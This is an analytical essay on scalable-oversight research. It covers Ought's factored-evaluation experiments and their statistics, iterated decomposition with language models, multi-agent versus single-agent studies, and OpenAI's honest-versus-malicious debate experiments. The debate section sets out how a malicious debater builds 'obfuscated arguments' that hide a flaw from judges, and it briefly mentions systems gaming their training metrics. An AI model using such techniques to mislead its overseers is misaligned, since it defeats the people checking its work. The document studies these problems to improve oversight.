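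The rule also rejects many sound arguments when judges make occasional mistakes. The depth-2 trees had 4.2 steps on average. If each sound step passes with probability 0.9, independently of the others, a tree of that size passes with probability 0.9⁴·², or about 64%. More than a third of true claims would fail even though the judges were right about nine steps in ten. (If mistakes tend to cluster in the same trees, perhaps because some reviews are confusing, more of the other trees will pass.)

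False claims also become easier to reject. Suppose a tree has three sound steps and one flawed step, and judges reject the flawed step 60% of the time. The tree then fails about 71% of the time, but 11 of those 71 percentage points come from cases where the judges missed the flaw and wrongly rejected a sound step. A high rejection rate for false claims therefore does not by itself show that judges can find the flaws in them.

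The chance of rejecting a sound tree grows quickly with depth. Ought hoped that trees of depth 5 would eventually settle a wider range of claims than trees of depth 2. If every claim in a depth-5 tree rests on three subclaims, except at the lowest level, where claims rest on quotes, the tree has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 steps. If each step had a 90% chance of passing, about three sound trees in a million would pass. For half of them to pass, each step would have to pass 99.4% of the time. Larger trees would need much more reliable judgments or a less strict rule.

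One way to soften the rule is to review the rejections. *Theoria* (2026) describes a system in which language models are told to look for errors in separate steps of mathematical reasoning. A further check, called a pedantry filter, can overturn a rejection only if every objection the judge listed is cosmetic. This could reinstate sound steps that overly strict judges rejected, without overriding serious objections listed alongside trivial ones. It would not help if the judge had misunderstood the step.

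### Results at three depths

The experts wrote 51 trees about 51 reviews. Ought limited its main analysis to the 49 trees in which at least four people had rated each step. Of these, 24 had true root claims and 25 had false ones. The dataset contained 2,722 ratings: 826 at depth 0, 344 at depth 1 and 1,552 at depth 2. The depth 2 ratings covered 207 steps.

Without evidence, participants could not tell the true claims from the false ones. Their median rating was 50% for both. When Ought asked them to guess, they guessed 20 of the 51 claims correctly, which is somewhat less than half but within the range that chance would often produce. This check was useful because if people could guess a claim from general knowledge about films, their ratings would be weak evidence of how well they judged the argument for it.

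Ought measured precision (the share of accepted claims that are true), recall (the share of true claims that are accepted) and accuracy (the share of all verdicts that are correct). It cared most about precision, because a malicious expert succeeds when the judges accept a false claim. For each depth, Ought chose the percentile and threshold that gave the highest recall while keeping precision above 80%.

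| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 72 | 30 | 1 |
| Threshold (%) | 59 | 69 | 23 |
| True claims accepted | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| True claims rejected | 23 | 16 | 14 |
| False claims accepted | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| False claims rejected | 26 | 24 | 24 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Recall | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Precision | 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

The counts add up to 51 trees at depths 0 and 1 but 49 at depth 2. Ought describes the data as having 49 trees at every depth, so it apparently included the two incomplete trees when calculating accuracy at depths 0 and 1. Two trees cannot change the accuracy figures much, but the gap between depths 1 and 2 is so small that they still make a precise comparison harder.

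At depth 2, the method judged 34 of 49 claims correctly. Rejecting every claim unread would have been right for 25 of them, or 51%. The method did better because it accepted ten true claims and only one false one, but it still rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. If the steps were independent, a pass rate of 10 in 24 would mean that each step in a true tree passed about 81% of the time.

The 95% Wilson confidence interval for 34 out of 49 runs from about 55% to 80%, so the real accuracy could be only slightly better than rejecting everything, or good enough to be quite useful. Precision is even less certain, because Ought's method accepted only 11 claims at this setting. The interval for 10 out of 11 runs from about 62% to 98%.

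Both intervals are also too optimistic, because they are calculated as if the percentile and threshold had been fixed in advance, when Ought chose them after seeing which claims were true. If each can be any whole number from 0 to 100, there are about 10,000 combinations, and some will fit chance patterns in the 49 trees.

The depth-0 results give a rough idea of how much this fitting can achieve. Those judges had no evidence and did no better than chance, yet with the right settings their precision was 1.0. That figure is meaningless because the method accepted only two claims, and both happened to be true. The method accepted nine true claims at depth 1 and ten at depth 2, which suggests that the quotes and arguments did help the judges. The comparison is imperfect because the depth-0 claims had more than twice as many ratings per step, which makes accidental patterns less likely.

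There is little sign that the subclaims helped. At depth 2, the method accepted one more true claim and one fewer false claim than at depth 1. The 95% interval for accuracy at depth 1, about 51% to 76%, covers most of the interval for depth 2. Ought acknowledged that its results did not show whether the two depths differed significantly, and some depth-2 judges also had the advantage of more text to read. Whether depth 2 beats depth 1 matters more for factored evaluation than whether it beats guessing, because the method is meant to let people judge things they could not judge without dividing the argument.

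### How the settings changed the result

Ought published three other settings for the depth-2 trees:

| Percentile | Threshold (%) | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25 | 50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50 | 75 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The arguments and ratings are the same in every row. The middle row seems a natural choice for someone who has not seen the data. Judging by its figures, the method accepted 12 of the 24 true claims and 8 of the 25 false ones, a gap that could easily arise by chance. Accuracy is even lower with the median and a 75% threshold, which only a quarter of true claims pass.

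The most successful settings use the 1st percentile of the ratings. With seven ratings, this is the lowest rating plus 6% of the distance to the next one, so it is almost the same as the lowest. In effect, any judge could veto the whole argument by rating a single step below about 23%. This is a strange form of ensembling, since one careless judge could get a true claim rejected.

A veto also makes the verdict depend on how many people rate a step. If each judge has a 5% chance of giving a sound step a very low rating, the step survives four judges 81% of the time but twelve judges only 54% of the time. Ought required at least four ratings per step but let the number vary, partly to give its participants a steady supply of work. Some arguments may therefore have passed or failed because of how many ratings their steps received.

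The veto worked better than an average partly because the judges were too trusting, which made low ratings more informative than high ones. Most steps had an average rating above 50%, even when the expert thought the claim was false. Nearly everyone gave high ratings to a few true claims, but no false claim received low ratings from nearly everyone.

Ought had expected ensembling to smooth out occasional errors by people who mostly agreed, but the ratings of a single step were often scattered widely across the scale. Ought suspected that the task was unclear and suggested starting again with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic. Better instructions might fix the problem if judges disagree because they understand "likely" differently, but will help much less if the quotes support several readings.

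The judges noticed some very bad steps. At the 25th percentile, nine trees with false claims had at least one step rated below 25%, compared with only one tree with a true claim. Rejecting just those ten trees would have given the right verdict for 32 of the 49 claims (65%), but it would have meant accepting the other 16 false claims. This is the best evidence in the study that separate judges can identify a flawed argument.

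### Why judges accepted false claims

To understand the mistakes, Ought examined the trees that its method misclassified when it used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. It counted nine false positives (false claims that the method accepted) and listed nine different trees. Its published precision of 0.60 and recall of 0.50 at the same setting imply only eight. With nine, precision and accuracy would both be 0.57. Ought did not explain the difference, which is too small to affect its account of the causes.

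In eight of the nine cases, judges failed to notice that an important piece of evidence was missing. In one tree, about a film banned in China, the root claim was that the reviewer was glad the film's political statement had reached audiences worldwide despite the ban. The four subclaims were that he emphasised the film's political view of Chinese history, emphasised its criticism of Chinese Communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban.

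None of the subclaims establishes that the politics pleased him. He was excited that people would see the film's artistic treatment of history. Someone reading quickly will probably still find the argument convincing. The first three subclaims are about politics and the fourth is about his pleasure at the film's spread, so it is natural to assume that the politics caused the pleasure.

The judge of the root step could see the root claim and all four subclaims, which was enough to notice the gap, so dividing the argument is not to blame for this failure. The mistake would have been easier to find for someone who had read the whole review and knew what the reviewer admired. But a careful judge could have found it by asking what exactly the reviewer was glad about.

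The second expert could not point this out, because the rules allowed only quotes and the reviewer was unlikely to have written that his excitement had nothing to do with politics. In the 2019 game, or in an ordinary debate, the honest expert could have written that the subclaims never connect the reviewer's excitement to the politics. Ought proposed letting experts make claims in their rebuttals, each with supporting quotes and a rebuttal in turn. This seems a good remedy for arguments that leave something out, although the malicious expert could use the same freedom to raise misleading objections to true claims.

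Ought also attributed eight of the nine false positives to steps that were too complex. Judges had to weigh small differences in wording and work out how a rebuttal related to the evidence, all in one supposedly simple step. In three trees, ambiguous or figurative quotes misled judges who lacked the context, and in two the rebuttals were badly chosen. A tree can have more than one of these causes, so the counts overlap.

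Simpler steps should make the judges more reliable, but Ought recognised that they would also require larger trees. Under the weakest-link rule, splitting a step can therefore help or hurt a true claim. If splitting one step into three raises the pass rate for sound steps from 90% to 95%, all three pass only 86% of the time. The split helps the true claim only if each new step passes more than 96.5% of the time.

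### Why judges rejected true claims

Ought counted 12 false negatives, true claims that the method rejected. In eight of them, the experts made mistakes while building the tree. Some wrote vague claims or chose quotes that did not clearly support them, and others made a subclaim more specific than the argument needed. For example, if Ebert's review shows that he found a film moving, an expert gains nothing by claiming that he found it moving from the opening scene, and the added detail may cause her argument to be rejected under the weakest-link rule.

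Ought believed that giving the experts more feedback and having a second person check their work would prevent many of these mistakes. That is plausible, so the experiment probably understated how well judges could do with good arguments. But checking would presumably also improve the arguments for false claims, so recall might rise while precision fell.

Six of the true claims relied on ambiguous or indirect evidence. A paragraph in one review describes a woman named Ruth who puts up with a racist at the nursing home where she works, a driver whose truck belches smoke, and a stranger who gives away the plot of her book. The paragraph as a whole makes the film sound good, but you can't tell much about the film's quality from any single sentence, so an expert who wants to prove that the reviewer liked it has no obvious line to quote.

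Ought described some of these failures as fundamental limits of factored evaluation with small trees, and expected larger trees to do better. A larger tree could include more of the paragraph, but that may not be enough, because each judge would still see a neutral sentence about a truck or a book. Someone would have to explain how the sentences work together, and the judges would have to be able to check that explanation without reading the sentences together. Both would be harder with a longer text.

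Up to 8 of the 21 errors may reflect doubtful labels rather than mistakes by the judges. Ought treated the opinion of the expert who had read the review as the truth, but later decided that three of the accepted claims it had labelled false were "not necessarily false", and that the truth of five rejected claims was ambiguous. These errors can't simply be subtracted from the total, because Ought looked for doubtful labels only among the errors. Some verdicts it counted as correct may also have matched doubtful labels by luck.

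### Flaws in the design

The choice of claims limits how far the results apply. Ought's employees wrote both the root claims and the arguments, and were told to pick the claims that depth-2 trees would support best. The claims also stayed close to the text, because small trees cannot support a long chain of inference. Ought took the mixed results as some reassurance that it had not happened to pick unusually convenient claims. But judges who struggled with claims chosen to suit the method would probably struggle more with randomly selected ones.

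The false arguments may also have been too easy to reject. Ought suggested that untrained experts may be worse at defending false claims than true ones. In that case, judges could reject many false claims because the arguments were clumsy, and they would do much worse against a more skilful liar. If the experts found it hard to write good rebuttals to certain types of claim, that could bias the results in the opposite direction.

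Judges did not always work in isolation either, because the pool of participants was small and many people rated more than one step of the same tree. A judge who had already seen the quotes about the ending of a thriller might remember them when asked whether its subclaims supported the root claim. Ought tried to avoid such assignments, asked people to report ratings that earlier work had influenced, and discarded those ratings. Nobody saw both the depth-1 and the depth-2 version of a tree. These were reasonable precautions, but people may not notice when something they read earlier influences them.

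Ought recommended preregistering the next study. It had set a threshold before this one, based on earlier work, but the new design was too different for the threshold to be useful. It also made small changes to the judges' instructions while collecting the data. Ought did not think these changes had affected the results in any important way, and it presented the whole analysis as exploratory, which is fair. The study is most useful as a way to score factored evaluation and as a collection of failures to learn from, and its accuracy figures are best treated as rough estimates.

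### What happened to the dataset

Ought released all the trees, ratings and explanations, hoping that other researchers would improve on its results. Nobody appears to have reanalysed the data or repeated the experiment. Evans (2020) shared the findings on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers often discuss their work, in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. The only commenter there, long-standing contributor Wei Dai, found the experiments "not very conclusive" and asked what had happened to the further ones Ought had planned, but nobody replied.

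Ought's leaders were later asked a similar question, whether anyone was still researching factored cognition apart from its use in Elicit. jungofthewon was not sure. Andreas Stuhlmüller, posting as stuhlmueller, said Sam Bowman at New York University and Alex Gray at OpenAI were interested in working on it. He also pointed to machine-learning research that builds an answer through small, locally coherent steps. Neither leader mentioned another experiment with claim trees and human judges.

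*Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) applies some of the same methods to a different task, using language models to find limitations that scientific papers do not state. A model playing a sceptic makes a criticism and supports it with a quote, another defends the paper, and the sceptic then revises or withdraws the criticism. A moderator decides whether to add a more specific criticism underneath. The system stops at depth 1 because going deeper found few additional limitations and substantially reduced precision. This suggests that deeper trees are not always better, but it is only weak evidence about Ought's trees, whose extra levels were meant to support an existing claim rather than generate new ones.

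A reanalysis of Ought's data could settle some of the doubts about its results. Someone could choose the percentile and threshold using 48 of the trees, apply them to the remaining one, and repeat this until every tree had been left out once. The settings would then no longer be fitted to the claims used to measure accuracy. The dataset could also show which claims the method judged differently at depths 1 and 2, a comparison Ought considered one of the most interesting next steps. The judges' written explanations might then show whether the subclaims helped them or merely gave them more chances to say no.

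## Iterated decomposition: language models in place of participants

After the film-review experiment, Ought replaced its human participants with language models. Elicit began as a tool for forecasters (Ought, October 2020), but by 2022 it mainly helped researchers review scientific literature.

### Why Ought left the human experiments

Ought's *AMA*, a question-and-answer session on an online forum in August 2022, gives the clearest explanation. In the human experiments, choosing a task had been about as hard as choosing the method to test. Ought could have used essays, SAT questions, film reviews or forecasts. When an experiment failed, the staff could not easily tell whether factored cognition had failed or they should have picked a simpler task. The findings seemed brittle and unlikely to carry over to real use. With a product, users' needs help determine which tasks to study.

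This fits the earlier record, but building a product makes it harder to learn about decomposition. Ought acknowledged that a larger model might be the best solution to some of Elicit's problems. It also described the models of 2022 as barely good enough to stand in for crowd workers. Three years earlier, models were much further from that level. Ought (2019) explored whether language models could split up questions automatically and got 30% accuracy on Complex Web Questions, a standard set of test questions.

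### Process and outcomes

In *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes*, Ought (2022) contrasted two ways of training an AI system. Trainers who supervise outcomes adjust the whole system until its final results score well. Trainers who supervise the process check that each step is sensible. Engineers had process-based reasons to expect the James Webb Space Telescope to work, since they knew how its modules worked and its deployment followed a well-understood plan.

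In process supervision, each part of a system has its own job, and people can judge how well it does that job without looking at the final score. Designing such parts requires factored cognition. Giving a system labelled parts is not enough. The game-playing program MuZero has a component that looks like a model of the world, but training adjusts all the components together to win games, so that component need not represent anything a person would recognise.

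Ought preferred this because some outcomes arrive too late to train on, and because a system can learn to game whatever its trainers measure. The same reasons had led it to factored cognition. But it conceded that training a system as a whole can almost always improve any single score, and that research on vision and language had already moved from structured systems to ones trained that way.

A commenter on the version that Ought posted on LessWrong thought that limited human supervision might be better used to specify the desired outcome. This objection is strong where people can observe the outcome fairly soon, but weaker for the questions Ought cared about most, whose outcomes take decades. Reppert and colleagues do cite a 2022 comparison on mathematical word problems in which process supervision, meaning feedback on each step, improved the reasoning but required more human labelling.

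### Finding the step that fails

Iterated decomposition starts with a minimal split of the task. The developer runs the program on cases with known answers, looks for the step that caused each error, improves that step and runs the program again. The improvement may be a further split, better instructions or some worked examples.

The developer finds the faulty step with ICE, the Interactive Composition Explorer, which Ought (2022) released that October along with a tutorial, the *Factored Cognition Primer*. ICE records the inputs and outputs of every step of a program and displays the steps as a tree. The developer can start from a wrong answer and follow the tree down to the step that received good information and returned something false.

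Reppert and colleagues worked through an example from medicine in which the program had to read a paper on a randomised controlled trial and report whether the trial used a placebo and, if so, what it was. Such a trial randomly assigns participants to groups, called arms, and compares the results. One arm may receive a placebo, an imitation of the treatment without its active ingredient.

Elicit's existing program answered questions about a trial's placebo in two steps. A ranking model called monoT5 picked the most relevant paragraph, and OpenAI's language model text-davinci-002 answered from that paragraph alone. The program correctly identified whether a trial had a placebo in 71% of 48 test trials, and correctly described the placebo in 25% of the 20 trials tested for description.

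All 14 misclassified trials had used a placebo, and each time the first step missed the paragraph that stated this most clearly. In a vitamin C trial, for instance, it selected a paragraph comparing the two groups' results instead of the one identifying the placebo as 5% dextrose in water.

The developers therefore added two ways to classify a trial. One followed the reasoning they used when reading a paper themselves: list the arms, describe each one, decide whether any looks like a placebo, and decide whether participants could tell which arm they were in. The other checked whether each paragraph showed that the trial had used a placebo, then combined the answers. Together, the two methods raised accuracy from 71% to 98%.

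The traces in ICE showed that almost all of this gain came from the paragraphs. Whenever the first method found a likely placebo arm, it also concluded that participants might be able to identify their arm, so it returned "unclear". It did this even for a trial of the antibiotic azithromycin that was described in its paper as using an identically labelled placebo bottle. The final score alone would not have shown that the first method, the more carefully reasoned half of the program, contributed almost nothing.

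Classifying the trials did not take much reasoning, either. A simple search for words such as "open-label" and "placebo" was right 94% of the time, two trials fewer than the program. But it described the placebo correctly in only 10% of cases, because papers often spread that information over several passages. For the description, the developers had the model compare paragraphs in pairs, rank them and answer from the best few. Accuracy rose from 25% to 65%, or from 5 to 13 of the 20 trials. That is a large improvement, but with so few trials the 95% Wilson interval for the new figure is about 43% to 82%.

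### The three results

The other two tasks were to report how well participants in each arm kept to their treatment (adherence) and to answer questions about natural language processing (NLP) papers from the QASPER dataset. The baseline for all three tasks was Elicit's two-step program.

| Task | Test set | Baseline | Best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing the placebo | 20 trials | 25% | 65% |
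| Reporting adherence | 135 trial arms | 53% | 70% |
| Questions on NLP papers | 100 questions | 38% | 69% |

The papers gave information about adherence for only 56 of the 135 arms, so a program that always answered "not mentioned" would have been right for the other 79, or 59%. The best program beat that by 11 percentage points.

Only part of the improvement came from changing how the program divided the work. For adherence, a better method of selecting paragraphs raised accuracy from 53% to 61%, and giving the model examples worked by experts then raised it to 70%. On the NLP questions, the same two changes raised accuracy from 38% to 55% and then to 69%. But adding a step to reread the selected paragraphs and keep only those judged necessary lowered adherence accuracy from 61% to 54%.

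The baselines also split the work into two steps, so these figures do not compare divided work with undivided work. Reppert and colleagues came closest to that comparison by putting as much of each paper as would fit into a single prompt. This described the placebo correctly 30% of the time, compared with 65% for the best program. However, text-davinci-002 could handle only 4,096 tokens (word fragments) at once, including its reply, and much of the reason for splitting the work disappears when a model can read the whole paper at once.

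### What the figures leave open about human judges

None of this shows how well people with short contexts can judge an argument. The supervisor in iterated decomposition is a developer who has the correct answers and can read the entire paper. She knows the program has made a mistake before she starts looking for it. A judge in the film-review experiment saw only one step and had to decide whether anything was wrong.

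The program's mistakes were also accidental. monoT5 missed the paragraph about dextrose, but nobody had chosen a misleading one to replace it, as a malicious expert would have done, perhaps adding a plausible explanation. The programs produced answers, which makes this factored generation, whereas Ought's last two human experiments tested evaluation. Still, the results suggest that many questions about a paper can be answered from a few well-chosen paragraphs, which is useful to know when designing a task for human judges.

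### Whether splitting still helps stronger models

Models have improved greatly since text-davinci-002, and the case for splitting tasks to make models more accurate has narrowed. *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared single models with systems that divide work among several model "agents" in a range of applications, and found that the advantage of dividing the work shrank as the models improved.

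Some of the advantage may have come from extra computation. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared single agents with multi-agent systems on questions that require several linked facts, giving each the same budget of thinking tokens, the text a model generates while reasoning. With 500 tokens, a single agent averaged 39.0% accuracy, a chain of agents working on successive steps averaged 37.6%, and agents working on separate subtasks in parallel averaged 34.2%. With 100 tokens, the chain did better than the single agent, but Tran and Kiela say that this is too few for useful reasoning.

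They also offer a theoretical argument. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M the messages that agents pass on after reading C. Since M is made from C, it cannot contain more information about Y than C does (in information theory notation, I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M)). An ideal reader of C therefore does at least as well as an ideal reader of M. The argument depends on the single agent making perfect use of what it sees, but real models tend to get worse as their context fills up.

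Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, modelled this trade-off. A single agent carries a growing record of its work, which makes each step more likely to fail. A fresh agent avoids this problem but loses information because it receives only a summary. If step t fails with probability εₜ, the whole task succeeds with probability (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂)…, reduced further by each handover. In their illustration, an agent checks a ledger one transaction at a time. Its failure rate starts at about 1% per step and reaches 5% by the 22nd, and each handover reduces the probability of success by about 2%. At these rates, a single agent would complete six steps 92% of the time, compared with 91% for agents that hand over after every fifth step. Over 20 steps, the single agent would succeed 57% of the time and the agents that hand over 71%.

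Anchan and Sen then measured both effects on a real ledger task and predicted that splitting the task would start to help at 10 steps. The divided system outperformed the undivided one at 20, 50 and 100 steps, with success rates within 9 percentage points of the predictions. They tested one model on one task and ran nothing shorter than 20 steps, so they did not test the predicted crossover at 10.

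How the work is divided also matters. Anchan and Sen cite a study by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which an expert's decomposition raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5 on a task with a lot of context. Six automated frameworks for dividing work mostly did worse than asking one model several times and taking the most common answer. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) reports that teams of small models can outperform much larger single models, but their performance depends mainly on the model that plans and assigns the work. Ought's judges had a similar difficulty in 2019, since they often did not know what to ask.

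The modular design may also work without separate agents. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, a 2026 study of skill libraries, found that one model with a library of instructions for different subtasks was about as accurate as a team of agents and used 54% fewer tokens, at least while the library was small.

Gowda (2026), in *Decompose, Don't Expand*, tested a different kind of split, in which ordinary code handles the parts of a task that have a definite answer. On 88 test cases that involved turning written requests into edits of a 3D scene, the split raised the score of a model with about 0.5 billion parameters from 27% to 85%. It raised the score of Claude Fable 5.1, a frontier model, only from 89% to 90%. Fable became better at identifying which objects to edit (68% to 91%) but worse at choosing the operation (100% to 86%), because the code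 made mistakes that the model had not made. This is one small study in one domain, but it shows that a split that greatly helps a weak model can make a strong one worse at part of the task.

### Whether divided work is easier to check

Splitting a task could still be worthwhile for a strong model if it helped people check the work. Reppert and colleagues point out that when a model writes out its reasoning and then answers, nobody can be sure the answer depended on that reasoning. If a separate call receives only the written reasoning and has no other way to solve the task, its answer must depend on it. The narrow messages that lose information in Tran and Kiela's argument thus also make an answer traceable, and a supervisor might reasonably accept a small loss of accuracy for that.

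There is much less evidence on whether dividing the work helps people find mistakes than on whether it improves accuracy. The placebo traces helped developers find faults, but those developers had the answers. Reppert and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Xie and colleagues in which asking a model subquestions helped human participants tell when it was right. However, Gao and colleagues had to propose special methods for identifying which agent in a divided system had made an error, so separate steps do not make the faulty one obvious. The comparisons by Tran and Kiela and by Anchan and Sen measure whether the systems get the right answer, not whether a person without an answer key would catch more of their mistakes when the work is divided.

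## OpenAI's physics debates and arguments with hidden flaws

In the second half of 2019, while Ought was dividing the judge's work among many people, a team at OpenAI tested debate with a single judge. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe their search for rules under which an honest expert would reliably beat a malicious one.

The two projects had people in common. Christiano had suggested a strategy for Ought's game, and Erol Akbaba, who devised another, took part in OpenAI's debates as a contractor. William Saunders, who ran the film-review experiment, later built the web interface for the debates. Elizabeth Barnes and her colleagues also discussed their work with Stuhlmüller and others at Ought.

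### Physics questions and a 90% target

The team first tried questions about texts that only the experts could read in full, similar to Ought's. It then settled on *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics but a careful grasp of concepts. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The level stays the same. Floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the trapped air weighs almost nothing, so the meltwater fills the space that the ice cube took up below the surface. A judge can read the whole question and still get it wrong, because the judge lacks the experts' skill rather than information. This is closer to the problem of supervising an AI system that understands more than its supervisors.

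Good questions were hard to find, because the experimenters needed ones that attentive judges often got wrong but whose answers the experts could explain. A question about slinkies caused trouble because videos showed what happened, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could explain it. Other questions had a reasonable case for a second answer, which became clear only when someone tried to argue for it.

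The team originally planned a conventional experiment in which experts would take turns writing statements of up to 350 characters and crowd workers would judge the transcripts. The team would then compare the judges' accuracy with that of their guesses before reading anything and their answers after reading a single explanation of either the right or a wrong answer. But the crowd workers rushed, so the team switched to better judges who could interact with the experts. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when very capable and motivated judges spent about an hour.

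After that, there seemed little point in measuring a small advantage over a baseline. In theory, honesty should have a systematic advantage, and the team wanted a target that would make one obvious. It decided that judges should identify the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. The team could quickly see whether a set of rules came anywhere near this, so it ran most debates internally, looked for a failure, changed the rules and tried again.

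This was a sensible way to find faults, but it gives outsiders little evidence for judging the rules. The write-up gives no accuracy figure for any version of them, and the people who decided whether a rule had helped were largely those who had designed it.

### Forcing the experts to settle one disagreement

In free-text debates, the malicious expert could avoid discussing the weak part of an argument. When an honest expert asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied, the malicious expert pretended not to understand and replied with a new question. Judges lost track of which questions were still unanswered, and the experts often repeated their most persuasive points.

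The revised rules make this harder. In each round, both experts write an argument of two to four claims in at most 250 characters. They then write objections to each other's arguments, under the same limit. An expert can concede an objection, which then becomes part of the argument, or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the whole subject of the next round. When no challenged objections remain, or the debate reaches a set depth, the judge decides who won the last round, and that expert wins the debate.

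The experts write at the same time because whoever frames the problem first may have an advantage. A malicious expert might build a misleading framework from individually true claims, leaving the honest expert to attack it instead of explaining the right approach. Under the new rules, both experts have to build an argument as well as criticise one.

Judges decided only the last round, so they didn't have to compare two large arguments on an unfamiliar subject. They could read the earlier rounds for context, but were meant to concentrate on the final, narrow claim. They also assumed that one expert never lied, so clear evidence of a lie settled the debate. Like Ought's Most Interesting Branch, the procedure followed a single path, but here the team let the malicious expert choose which challenged objection to pursue, to make the test harder.

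### Cross-examination

The short texts created a new problem, because 250 characters are often too few to define a term. In a debate about an iceberg containing air, the malicious expert argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement increases, but the water doesn't spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill, but the displacement doesn't increase. The malicious expert could use whichever meaning supported the step being challenged.

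Cross-examination is meant to prevent this. An expert can ask a question of up to 200 characters to a copy of the opponent from the moment the opponent wrote the disputed text. The copy doesn't know which step is under attack, so it can't pick the convenient meaning. If the answer is consistent, the honest expert attacks the step that it makes false. If several copies contradict one another, she shows the judge the contradiction. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes little of the judge's time.

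The team illustrated this with a debate about counting primes. There are eight primes up to 20, but the malicious expert claims nine. The debate narrows to his claim that there are five up to 10, which he supports by counting three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". He has counted 5 twice if "between" includes 5, and otherwise 7 is the only prime in the range. Under cross-examination he says he meant numbers greater than 5, so the honest expert attacks the second count, and the judge only has to check the numbers from 6 to 10.

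Nobody can copy a human expert, so the team proposed two substitutes. The experts could return to an earlier round and replay the debate whenever an answer surprised the other side, which requires good faith. Or a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer the question, though the team had not tested this method when it published the rules.

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, listed further failures and the rules they had added in response:

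| Failure | Rule |
|---|---|
| True claims together give a false impression | The experts can debate which answer the claims support |
| The malicious expert keeps returning to the same question | Choosing the next topic costs a small part of the score |
| An expert overstates how certain a claim is | The score depends on the accuracy of the stated probabilities |
| The truth of one claim depends on another | When one expert asks a question, both experts give probabilities that assume the asker's answers to his or her own earlier questions are correct |

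The third rule is needed because simply picking a winner can reward overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the malicious expert says 99.99% while the other expert says 98%. If the judge prefers whoever gave the actual outcome a higher probability, the malicious expert wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead used a score based on the logarithms of the probabilities. With natural logarithms, the malicious expert scores about 0.02 points more than the other expert when the claim is true and about 5.3 less when it is false, so he does worse on average.

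### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes ran into a more serious problem while playing both experts in a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. She believed that without friction neither would, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual-motion machine. But she could also use Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

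Barnes and Christiano called such arguments obfuscated. Both experts know that the conclusion is false, but the argument is long, only a few of its steps are flawed, and neither expert knows which. The honest expert can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

They showed how to construct an argument with a hidden flaw in formal logic, where "A ⇒ F" (A implies F) is false only if A is true and F is false. Suppose the malicious expert wants to defend a false claim, F. He picks an unrelated claim, A, that both experts think has a 50% chance of being true, and argues that A is true and that A ⇒ F. Since F is false, exactly one of these two statements is false, but neither expert knows which.

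He then picks two more 50% claims, B and C, and splits each statement again. He supports A with "B ⇒ A" and "(B ⇒ A) ⇒ A". He supports A ⇒ F with "C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)" and "(C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)". Exactly one of the four is false:

| What is actually true | The false statement |
|---|---|
| A and C | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| A but not C | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| B but not A | B ⇒ A |
| Neither A nor B | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |

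If A, B and C are independent, each row has a 25% probability. Ten rounds of splitting produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, statements, and each has a less than 0.1% chance of being the false one. An honest expert who has to pick one path will almost certainly end at a true statement and lose.

The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because an honest argument may look the same. Every step of the honest argument is correct, but the malicious expert says there must be a mistake somewhere that he can't locate. Barnes and Christiano saw no general way for a judge to tell the two situations apart without checking a large share of the steps. If there were time for that, the experts could write out the whole argument and have someone check it.

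OpenAI's researchers found that they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. Honest arguments were often unwieldy too. In two partial examples, less than half of the tree already contained about 30 questions, and judges often had to be at least 99% confident about the smallest questions to favour the honest expert. Physicists can be sure of an answer because they have solved many similar problems, but they may be unable to turn that experience into a short argument that a layperson can check.

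There is less evidence that other experts would also fail to find the flaws. A reader asked whether anyone had shown the arguments to fresh experts and was told that this had not been done systematically. Barnes later said that her general recipe might not work for every claim, and that the honest experts in her experiments might have chosen fragile arguments when better ones existed.

Barnes and Christiano thought the problem also limited amplification, even though amplification has no malicious expert. The model may be unable to answer some of the subquestions, and its wrong answers then feed into the final one. The resulting tree of subquestions can look just like a good one from the top, and telling them apart may require unpacking the whole tree.

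Ought's film-review trees were too small for this problem to matter much, since they had about four steps and people rated every one. Ought's judges accepted false claims mostly because they overlooked gaps they could have seen. The problem would arise in larger trees with too many steps to check.

### Prover-estimator debate

One way to avoid obfuscation is to give up following a single path through the argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024) proposed debates that the honest side can win with a reasonable amount of computation, but the debaters must write out the full argument in steps that a human could judge. That could be far too long for the hardest questions. In May 2025 UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* still listed a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate needed. (UK AISI is the British government's AI Security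 Institute.)

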